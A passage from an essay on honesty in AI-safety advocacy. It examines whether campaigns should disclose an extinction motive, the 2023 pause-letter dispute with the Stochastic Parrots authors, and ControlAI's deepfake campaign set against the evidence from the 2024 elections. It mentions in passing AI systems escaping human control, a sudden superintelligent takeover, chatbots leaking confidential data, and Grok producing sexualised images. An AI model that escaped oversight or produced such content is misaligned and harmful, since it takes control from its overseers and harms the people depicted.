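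*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) distinguishes sincerity from candour. In ordinary usage, a sincere person believes what she says, and a candid person also volunteers what she might have kept back. A campaigner who would support audits for children's sake alone is sincere when she argues for them on that ground, but she is not candid if she never mentions her concern about extinction.

Rawls applies his requirement to judges, officials, candidates and the people who run candidates' campaigns. He exempts civil society, including associations of all kinds, so the requirement covers a senator who receives letters prompted by a non-profit's leaflet, but not the leaflet itself. An objection to what the leaflet omits therefore has to rest on something other than Rawls's rules for public office. The strongest objection is that supporters lose control over what their support is used for.

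Suppose a bill has two parts. One would require chatbot companies to respond safely to suicidal children, and the other would require independent tests of the most powerful models. An AI company offers to drop its opposition if the sponsors remove either part. Most of the parents who wrote to their senators would keep the protections for children, but the campaigner who negotiates on their behalf would keep the tests. If she gets her way, the parents will have lent their support to a law that no longer contains what they asked for. If they had known her priorities, they could have sent someone else to negotiate or made her promise in advance not to trade their part away.

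Motive therefore matters even when the stated reason is a good one. Neblo's *Motive Matters* gives the much uglier example of someone who opposes affirmative action out of dislike for Black people, although respectable arguments against it exist. Neblo wants reasonable people to disagree "for good reasons, not merely with good reasons". A wish to prevent human extinction is nothing like prejudice, but it does predict what the campaigner will do when her aims and her supporters' interests diverge. A hidden funder raises the same problem.

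Sunstein's account points to a similar risk. He notes that legislators often agree on a vague standard, such as "feasible" or "reasonable" regulation, and leave the details to people who were not part of the agreement. A law requiring "reasonable testing" could lead to tests of whether AI systems harm children, whether they help users with weapons, or both. An advocate with technical staff may well help write those standards after most parents have stopped paying attention.

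### Being effective and being honest

Climate scientists have faced a similar conflict. In 1989 Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists have an ethical duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with "simplified, dramatic statements" and "little mention of any doubts we might have". He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and Schneider hoped that meant being both.

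Critics have often quoted Schneider's remark about scary scenarios without its ending, where he hopes scientists can be both effective and honest. In the March 1996 issue of *APS News*, a physicists' newsletter, Julian Simon misattributed to him the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider (1996) replied that he had been objecting to a soundbite culture that leaves no time for caveats, not recommending exaggeration. The full passage supports him on exaggeration but is less reassuring about omission. He did say that scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and his hope is little help to someone with thirty seconds on television.

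His practical advice is more useful. He advised scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to publish at every length from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and its odds are scientific questions, whereas "what to do" is a choice about values. A short leaflet that refers readers to a longer, franker document follows this advice and would usually pass the onion test too.

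Leaving out a possible catastrophe because it is uncertain can also mislead the audience. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) examines how scientists can communicate usefully while being honest about what they do not know. One of its examples is sea-level rise in the fourth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The panel was too uncertain about how fast the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might break up to include this fully in its projections. A reader who took the published range as complete could therefore have underestimated the danger. This is an argument for mentioning extinction in discussions of AI, as well as for stating the doubts about it.

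### Four versions of one leaflet

Suppose a small group whose staff worry mainly about humans losing control of AI wants parents to support the two-part bill. It drafts four versions of a leaflet, all of which begin with the fourteen-year-old and describe the bill accurately. The *motive disclosed* version adds, "Our main concern is that future AI could escape human control. We think this bill would help with that too." The *motive unmentioned* version leaves those sentences out. The *"only" version* replaces them with "This is only about children." The *exaggerated version* leaves out the motive and adds, "Chatbots are driving thousands of children to suicide," although the group knows of five reported cases.

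| Leaflet | Disclosure test | Onion test | Bok's publicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive disclosed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Motive unmentioned | Depends on how the group would use the support | Passes if its name and website show its wider purpose | Doubtful, because one more sentence would have been truthful |
| "This is only about children" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Harm exaggerated | Misses the exaggeration | Fails if the real figure would shock readers | Fails |

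The leaflet that does not mention the motive is the hard case, and its wording alone does not determine whether it is deceptive. If the group prints its usual name, links to a website that explains its fears, and has promised not to trade away the protections for children, few parents would have grounds to feel cheated. If it has set up a separate organisation called something like Parents for Safe Chatbots, the same words help to hide who is behind the leaflet. Even the first version shows only what *Deep Honesty* calls shallow honesty, like an optimistic funding application whose author does not mention her own concerns about the project.

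Whether "This is only about children" is a lie depends on what "this" means. If it means the bill, the sentence is false, because the bill also covers powerful models in general. If it means the leaflet, the group could argue that the sentence is technically true. By Saul's argument, that defence would not help much, because the group wrote the sentence to stop readers from suspecting another purpose, and it does that on either reading.

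The exaggerated version reveals a gap in the disclosure test. A parents' group with no hidden motive could print the same false figure and still pass the test, because its supporters already know its main reason. The group also has a separate duty to be accurate about the harm. It could meet that duty by writing, "We know of five reported cases, and nobody knows how many more there are," which is true and still alarming. There is also a practical reason to prefer the accurate wording. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay on how advocates should respond to frightening AI incidents, points out that overstated certainty gives listeners an easy excuse to dismiss the speaker.

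Schwartzman's standard applies the same way to all four versions. If the staff think the bill is a bad way to protect children, disclosing their motive does not make their argument about children sincere unless they also say they find that argument insufficient.

### The price of exposure

Some advocates reject deception for a practical reason, which is that people find out. Suppose that bridging without disclosure gains a campaign 10 points of public support, and that exposure of its main motive costs 30. If *p* is the probability of exposure, the expected change in support is:

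10 − 30*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below 10/30, so concealment has an expected benefit only if the chance of exposure is less than one in three. That assumes the original 10-point gain remains after exposure; if exposure wiped it out as well as causing the 30-point loss, the threshold would fall to one in four.

Both figures are invented, and comparing a concealed motive with no bridging at all makes concealment look better than it should. The group could also have written about children and disclosed its motive. If a leaflet that did so gained 7 points, concealment would add only 3 more, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below one in ten. Disclosure may also have a downside, since Stevens and Clayton expect some listeners to distrust even an honest outsider.

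The calculation also covers only one campaign. A group that runs five campaigns, each with a 10% chance of exposure, has a 41% chance of being exposed at least once. Exposure also damages later campaigns, because legislators and journalists remember it. If exposure in the first campaign lost the group 30 points in that campaign and in each of the next four, the total loss would be 150 points, and the 10-point gain from the first campaign would be worth the risk only if the chance of exposure were below one in fifteen. AI companies opposed to a bill have the money to look for hidden motives and a strong incentive to publicise them, and those motives are much easier to find when advocates have written about extinction under their own names.

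Exposure also harms the group's allies. If the group lost 30 points and three allied organisations lost 10 each, the total loss would be 60, and the movement's break-even chance of exposure would be one in six. A group deciding whether to conceal its motive has no reason to count its allies' 30 points unless they can hold it to account. Some of those allies may be parents' organisations that never hid anything but would then have to explain that they are not a front for another group.

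Other omitted considerations favour concealment. A law may survive after its campaigners' deception is exposed, so a group that expects to win before anyone finds out could accept a higher risk of exposure. An advocate who believes the law might prevent human extinction may also think this matters more than any loss of reputation. But the same belief would justify almost any deception, and her opponents and allies can reason the same way about their own causes.

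At *p* = 0, the calculation gives no reason to be honest. A group certain that nobody would find out could lie to parents and keep its 10 points, but the parents would still have lost their say in the negotiations.

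## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of co-opting present harms

A campaign that starts from a familiar harm can also wrong the people who documented it. They may have worked on it for years with little money, and may object when a better-known group uses their findings to argue for something they don't want. This happened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months.

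### The letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The first two questions raise familiar harms and lead into two catastrophic ones. The institute stated its fear of losing control openly, so the letter would pass the disclosure test, but a footnote caused trouble.

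The letter opens by claiming that extensive research has shown AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The note to that sentence lists 12 works in alphabetical order, beginning with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model that strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding them.

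The four replied on 31 March in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed such measures in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They accused the institute behind the letter of addressing none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power. They wrote that the people AI systems affect most, including gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance, should have a say in decisions about AI.

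The institute's president, Max Tegmark, defended the citations in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that citing someone meant claiming only that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. This rule is reasonable, but the citation of *Stochastic Parrots* doesn't meet it. The sentence is about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and the paper's four authors replied that they had warned in it that such language deceives people about what the systems are. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the institute also cited, had a similar complaint. Her paper was about how present-day AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter.

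The two sides' demands overlapped more than the tone of the exchange suggests.

| Measure | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Yes | No |
| Ways to identify synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Holding developers responsible for harm | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking large pools of computing power | Yes | No |
| Required disclosure of training data and model designs | No | Yes |
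| Rules against exploitative labour practices | No | Yes |

The letter raised the issue of propaganda and proposed a remedy, so the claim that it addressed none of the present harms was too strong. But it left out the workers and the people whose data the companies had taken.

Critics of the letter and of the extinction statement that followed in May made three charges, each of which could be true without the others. They said that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, that safety advocates cite those harms and rely on the credibility of the people who documented them without adopting the remedies those people proposed, and that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies' interests.

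### Distraction

The simplest version of the distraction charge is that money and attention are limited. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, by Sætra and Danaher (2023), attributes this argument to the AI researcher Mark Riedl. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* pairs the letter's warning about losing control with a security problem that already existed in 2023, in which users could get chatbots to leak confidential information. It argues that science-fiction worries had diverted resources from such problems.

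AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has a more ambitious version. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that the diversion follows from the way many safety advocates reason. *Longtermism*, as they define it, is the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future and that a grant would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. The grant's expected value is:

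10,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000,000 lives

By this calculation, the grant is better than a health programme certain to save one million people. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess. If the true figure were one in 100 million, the grant would be expected to save only 100,000 lives and the health programme would be better. No experiment could settle which figure is right. Loi and colleagues call this false precision. They add that a person's right to fair treatment is hard to include in such a calculation, so the method favours harms that are easy to count.

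Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that talk of AI catastrophe makes the public forget present harms, but not against the idea that legislators and funders neglect them. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. The experiments also have no bearing on whether advocates used other people's work unfairly or whether companies benefited.

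Sætra and Danaher reply that organisations routinely manage very different risks at once. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while preparing for its whole business model to become untenable. They propose placing AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact and responding to each in proportion. In their example, extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely and has a lower impact.

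A matrix of this kind avoids one of AlgorithmWatch's complaints because its impact scale has a maximum. If extinction scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and discrimination scored 5 and 3, multiplying the scores would give 5 for extinction and 15 for discrimination. But someone has to decide that the impact of extinction is only five-thirds that of discrimination, which a longtermist would call absurd. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that many critics see measuring risk as itself political, and they doubt that the harshest critics would fill in a matrix.

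Another reply is that present harms and future catastrophe may belong to one process. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. If so, reducing disinformation could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

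Loi and colleagues describe a similar path, from human rights violations through the erosion of democracy to a failure to cooperate against existential threats, and complain that longtermists give it too little attention. This is the most promising common ground between the camps, though neither Kasirzadeh's hypothesis nor the path Loi and colleagues describe is an established forecast. Kasirzadeh confines her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie, so an advocate can't cite her to claim that every biased hiring tool brings extinction closer. Critics who oppose discrimination because it is unjust also may not welcome allies who object to it as a step towards collapse.

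### Borrowed harms and borrowed standing

The charge of co-optation is about who did the work and who decides how to use it. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sætra and Danaher report Bender's view that people focused on extinction are latecomers who overlook critics' longstanding work and are "not natural allies" of those critics. In a 2023 blog post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender also rejected talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical.

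The strongest form of the charge is that a safety group gains credibility from research on present harms, then uses it to promote measures the researchers did not choose. The researchers lose some control over what their findings appear to support. This can happen even if the group cares about the harms and never hides its motives.

The Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) calls discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers deeply concerning, and lists measures the institute had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. That support is evidence that the institute had adopted some of the critics' remedies. But the same document answers readers who think human-level AI is hype partly by mentioning a person who killed himself after talking to a chatbot. His death shows that an existing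 system can do harm, which is what the critics had been saying. The proposed pause exempted products already on the market, so it would not have affected the chatbot, although the letter's demands for audits and liability might have.

The institute's account of the drafting supports the critics' point about control. The institute says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. It does not name any of the *Stochastic Parrots* authors among those consulted.

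Two years earlier, Stix and Maas (2021) had proposed a better arrangement in *Bridging the Gap*. They apply Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy and suggest four areas where people with near-term and long-term concerns could work together: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technologies that let authorities or companies shape what citizens think. They fear that policymakers will treat a divided research community as competing interest groups.

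They also warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, and can achieve nothing if they settle on vague principles. By this standard, an agreement to ensure "responsible AI development" would be worthless, but one on a certification scheme with specified safety tests would not.

Stix and Maas's proposal would have favoured a joint letter in 2023 on identifying synthetic media and making developers liable, with each side arguing separately for its other demands. Such a letter would have answered the complaint about remedies, but not settled who gets credit for the ideas or who speaks for the alliance. Stix and Maas say little about either question.

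### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism (Kayser-Bril, 2026), makes the fullest case for the charge. It compares AI executives to tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives found a new method, which was to draw attention to future dangers while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Some executives signed the pause letter, but none of them paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril considers a secret plan unlikely and thinks the executives more probably saw that the story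 worked.

Loi and colleagues add that companies have a motive to warn of extinction, because they lose nothing by it if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Gebru and Torres go further in a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle" of ideologies. They trace the goal of building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that AGI's proponents use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

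The order of events in Brussels suggests that extinction talk weakened the Act but cannot prove it, because ordinary lobbying over costs could have had the same effect. Kayser-Bril also claims that a few years ago policymakers took "AI risks" to mean only proven ones. Sætra and Danaher cite a counterexample, a 2021 report in which the US National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" among existential risks. The argument that these warnings are free for companies holds only while nobody acts on them. The institute demanded a moratorium, mandatory audits and liability, all of which would cost companies money long before any catastrophe.

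AI companies disagree about regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that venture investors and OpenAI's president funded a network opposed to state AI laws in the 2026 US midterm elections, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants binding rules for the leading laboratories. This split makes it less plausible that the industry has a single strategy of promoting fear. But it also means that part of the safety movement depends on an AI company, so critics still have reason to check which rules that company would escape.

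Gebru and Torres's history matters for whom people should trust, but legislators cannot use it to judge whether an audit would work. Their conclusion is closer to some safety advocates' than the dispute suggests. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be given safety protocols, instead of attempting AGI. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Both proposals would stop companies from building the most ambitious systems, for very different reasons.

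### Cooperation and refusal since 2025

The refusal to cooperate has continued. In September 2025 Loi and colleagues wrote that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as longtermist frameworks dominate. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to a method that will always rank them first. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects even the shared vocabulary, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

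Joint work has gone further on weapons, one of the areas that Stix and Maas identified. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the United Nations human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Participants could support a treaty because such weapons already threaten civilians or because they fear where military AI will lead. But the institute's partners were humanitarian and human rights bodies, and the forum is not evidence of reconciliation with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*.

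AlgorithmWatch made dialogue conditional on longtermists abandoning their way of weighing risks, which is a bigger concession than the weapons campaign needed. But longtermists who made it would lose their main reason to trade away a partner's demands.

### Terms for a fair partnership

Giving fair credit would take the least effort. Before publishing its letter, the Future of Life Institute could have sent each cited author the sentence that cited them and asked whether their work supported it. Checking all 12 works would have taken a few days of emails. Bender and her co-authors would probably have objected to "human-competitive intelligence", and the institute could have rewritten the sentence or dropped the citation. It could also have acknowledged their earlier call for a way to identify synthetic media.

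Money is a harder issue because the two sides have such unequal amounts of it. Gage finds that the AI ethics faction had no political spending in the 2026 midterms, while committees aligned with AI safety and with populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million. A safety group that campaigns on the trauma of workers who filter chatbot outputs could fund more research on that trauma, or pay for those workers to attend hearings. The grant could not require recipients to endorse the group's other demands, or the group would be paying for the appearance of agreement. Some critics would still refuse the money, since DAIR in its statement criticizes academics who depend on Silicon Valley for funding.

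Giving partners a say over the demands matters most, and it has to begin before anyone drafts the letter or bill. If a bill combined protection for data workers with tests of powerful models, a workers' organisation and a safety group could each promise in writing not to trade away the other's part. Each would then have a veto, and the safety group might lose a testing law that it could have won alone. People who think that law might prevent extinction would be risking a great deal. If they won't accept that risk, they can still cite the research on data workers accurately and campaign for testing under their own name, but they should not present the workers as partners.

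## Deepfakes and election misinformation

Less than a year after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute joined ControlAI's campaign against a familiar harm, deepfakes. A *deepfake* is an AI-generated image, recording or video that convincingly imitates a real person without their consent. ControlAI, a non-profit that now campaigns mainly against the risk of extinction from AI, worked on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. It made one legal demand to address several harms, including sexual abuse, fraud and election deception. Later evidence supported some of its warnings much better than others.

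### The campaign and the letter

ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a statement of 31 January, called on governments to hold responsible everyone who helps make or spread a deepfake, including the companies that develop the AI. Three weeks later an open letter appeared under the same title. Its lead author was Andrew Critch, who had devised the onion test for honesty. According to the organisers' press release, PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024), the Center for AI Safety helped prepare or promote the letter, and ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute promoted it by email.

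Many signatories came from outside AI safety, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and Sarah Gardner, who runs a child-safety group. Tong (2024), in *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter*, counted over 400 names on the first morning, and the total later reached 1,655. Tong also reports that the organisers removed Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for her work on bias in facial recognition, from the list after publication, but gives no reason.

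The letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) calls on governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and make software developers and distributors liable if their safeguards are too easy to get round. It mentions catastrophic risk only in one vague sentence, which notes that many experts have warned of "significant harm to humanity". It then gives eight reasons why some early signers supported it. These include pornography, fraud and elections, but not extinction or loss of control, though the letter cautions that signers' reasons differ.

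The letter probably passes Critch's own onion test, because that warning and the opening sentence tell readers that some signers may have other concerns. ControlAI gave British legislators less notice of other concerns. The *Campaign Statement* it asked them to endorse describes deepfakes as a means to "produce sexual imagery, commit fraud, and undermine democracy" and mentions no wider danger from AI. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 legislators backed the campaign, along with a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". The coalition included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*.

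### Why the campaign wanted developers held liable

A takedown rule applies only after someone has posted a deepfake. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a ControlAI policy paper, objects that people can share a video hundreds of thousands of times before a platform detects it. The paper calls for laws that apply earlier, when fewer people are involved. A handful of developers train the models, other companies offer them to users, and a few large firms such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. Billions of people can then make deepfakes, sometimes in less than 30 seconds with a free app.

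Miotti and Wasil would make the companies liable for negligence. A developer would have to show that its model blocks requests for sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users can't easily get around this protection, and that the training data contain no illegal material. Companies that supply models or computing power would have to watch for misuse and cut off offenders, much as banks must check their customers' identities and report suspected money laundering.

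The proposal is relevant to catastrophic risk mainly because it would affect models that anyone can download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can record requests, block a user or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the model. Miotti and Wasil expect that under their rules malicious users could reach deepfake technology only through services that a company controls. Legislators who accepted this restriction for fake videos might later apply it to a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Identity checks on customers who rent computing power could also help governments learn who is training very large models.

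The proposal would therefore be partly a *transferable measure*, a rule adopted for a familiar harm that also reduces catastrophic AI risk. But it would impose liability only for deepfakes. It would not cover a language model that helped a user plan a cyberattack without imitating anyone's face or voice. A developer could also comply by improving one filter while leaving every other dangerous ability in place.

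Miotti and Wasil give little weight to watermarks, which both the pause letter and its critics had recommended. They cite research suggesting that a determined user can remove watermarks, and point out that a pornographic deepfake harms the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. The second point is a strong argument for preventing sexual deepfakes from being made. It applies less well to elections, where the main harm comes from voters believing the fake, so a label that couldn't be removed would help.

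### Competing explanations of the campaign

Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI who originated its later campaign on extinction, describes the deepfake work as an early stage in building the organisation. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) explains that ControlAI first ran short campaigns on many subjects, including extinction, to get its funding started. Once it had raised enough money, it turned to a sustained campaign on extinction. He found the results of the early methods unclear and says it was hard to know how much ControlAI had contributed to events around it.

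Critics who discussed his essay online were harsher. One called the deepfake campaign misleading, accused it of cherry-picking statistics, and guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith because its real purpose was to slow AI down. This critic thought that deepfakes alone did not justify substantial regulation of AI. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone, defended its claims about fraud and non-consensual pornography, and asked which passages had exaggerated the problem.

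An organisation can sincerely care about a cause and still choose it partly because donors will fund it, so the funding explanation doesn't rule out sincere concern about deepfakes. The critic's cost-benefit judgement doesn't prove bad faith either. By Schwartzman's standard, someone who shared that judgement would be insincere in running the campaign, but ControlAI's staff may have thought that sexual abuse and fraud were enough to justify the law.

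Whether ControlAI disclosed enough is a separate question. It is awkward for Alfour because *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which he co-wrote with Leahy, criticises people who want AI progress to stop but advocate only what seems feasible and are "tactical" about what they reveal. ControlAI did not hide its views on extinction. It had already campaigned on the subject around the Bletchley summit, and Miotti and Wasil's references include their own earlier paper on extinction risks. But a legislator who read only the campaign statement would not have seen those views.

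Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who endorsed the deepfake statement, later signed ControlAI's statement on extinction, so learning of the group's main concern evidently did not put him off. This is only partial evidence of how disclosure affects supporters, since the other 63 MPs may have reacted differently.

### The elections of 2024

More than half the world's population lived in countries with major elections in 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) describes widespread predictions of a "deepfake deluge" that year, and ControlAI called deepfakes "a growing threat to democratic processes around the world". In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the state's primary.

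Political deepfakes did become common. In a September report, the security company Recorded Future (2024) found deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries over the previous year. Thirty of those countries held elections during that period or had them due in 2024. But the count includes a country whether it had one crude deepfake or a thousand convincing ones, and it can't show whether they changed anyone's vote.

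In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the content would have cost without AI and concluded that a propagandist could have made something similar cheaply with an actor or ordinary editing software. If so, controls on AI models would have prevented little of the deception.

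The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar conclusion about Europe. Its researchers identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these had changed the results, but they worried that deepfakes incited abuse of politicians and left people unsure whether genuine material was real.

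These reviews cover only known cases and could miss a fake recording sent through private messages. Precautions may also have reduced the number of deepfakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of leading US candidates in the month before the presidential election. This partly supports ControlAI's view that developers can act before a deepfake exists, although many of the requests may have been jokes. On the available evidence, the predicted flood of deceptive content did not occur, and nobody has shown that deepfakes decided a major election in 2024.

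Evidence from 2025 supports the same conclusion but doesn't rule out the danger. *Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews in Taiwan and India, reports that deception was not the main purpose of political AI content. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, and sought to persuade people rather than fool them. In October, days before Ireland's presidential vote, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. People had feared this kind of well-timed deception. She still won by a wide margin, but a similar fake might affect the result of a close race.

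### Sexual deepfakes

Elections seem to have been a small part of the deepfake problem, judging by the campaign's own figures. According to the letter, pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online, and 99% of the people targeted were women. Elections, fraud and everything else made up at most 2% of videos, though the figure did not cover audio such as the Biden calls.

Several of the other statistics deserve caution. ControlAI said that deepfake fraud had risen by 3,000% in a year, a figure from Onfido, which sells identity checks. A 3,000% rise could mean an increase from 10 cases to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The organisers also used a 400% figure inconsistently. In the letter, it was the rise in deepfake sexual content between 2022 and 2023, but in the press release, it was the rise in all deepfake creation between 2019 and 2023.

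Deepfakes harm their victims whatever those percentages are. Miotti and Wasil describe a New Jersey high school where more than 30 girls learned in October 2023 that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That total includes images of people who may not exist or may have consented, but journalists documented that users had altered photographs of many real women.

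Sexual deepfakes can also affect politics. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that female politicians face deepfake pornography far more than male politicians do. If a woman leaves politics because of it, she has been seriously harmed and voters have lost a candidate, even if the images deceived nobody. Reviews of election misinformation could easily miss these harms.

### When the familiar harm proves smaller than claimed

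A wrong prediction about elections is almost no evidence about whether humans could lose control of AI, but it is evidence about the advocate's judgement. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks an advocate is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. She expects one in ten of a careful advocate's warnings to prove exaggerated, and four in ten of an alarmist's. After one exaggerated warning, the probability that the advocate is careful falls from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. Losing trust this way can be especially damaging for an advocate whose next warning is about extinction, because nobody can check that warning in advance.

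ControlAI's exposure to criticism was limited because it called election deepfakes a "growing threat" without predicting that they would decide a result, and because its claims about sexual imagery held up well. An advocate campaigning on sexual deepfakes alone would have had a strong case in 2024 and a stronger one in 2026. Adding elections brought urgency and media interest, but it also made the argument easier to attack because the election claim was its weakest part.

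### Laws on content and laws on models

The United States had no federal law aimed at deepfakes in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act places no duty on developers of the models that generate these images, and it doesn't cover election deepfakes.

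Two California laws passed in 2024 targeted deceptive election content. One required large platforms to block or label it, and the other restricted people from distributing it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both, ruling that the platform law conflicted with federal protection for websites that host other people's posts and that the other law violated the First Amendment. Miotti and Wasil had hoped that exceptions for satire and commentary, modelled on copyright and defamation law, would let deepfake rules survive such challenges. Even if the judge had upheld the California laws, they would not have constrained powerful models, because they regulated only content.

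Sharing sexual deepfakes was already a crime in Britain. After the Grok images spread in January 2026, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and the government brought into force a law against creating such images or asking for them. Baroness Owen, one of ControlAI's 64 supporters, had led the effort for that law in the House of Lords. Her role doesn't show that ControlAI influenced the law, and the law punishes users rather than developers.

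The government also proposed to criminalise supplying "nudification" tools designed to make these images. The offence would cover some developers, but it could exclude those of general-purpose models. Miotti and Wasil had identified the same weakness in an earlier British bill that depended on the supplier's intent, since a company can claim it built its tool for consensual uses.

The European Union's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, comes closest to the supply-chain demand. It amends the AI Act, whose prohibitions cover companies that put AI systems on the market as well as people who use them. The ban can therefore restrict what images a powerful model makes, but not what else the model does. If a company reliably prevented its model from undressing people in photographs, the ban would not require it to test whether the model could help with a cyberattack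 or escape its developers' control.

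## National security

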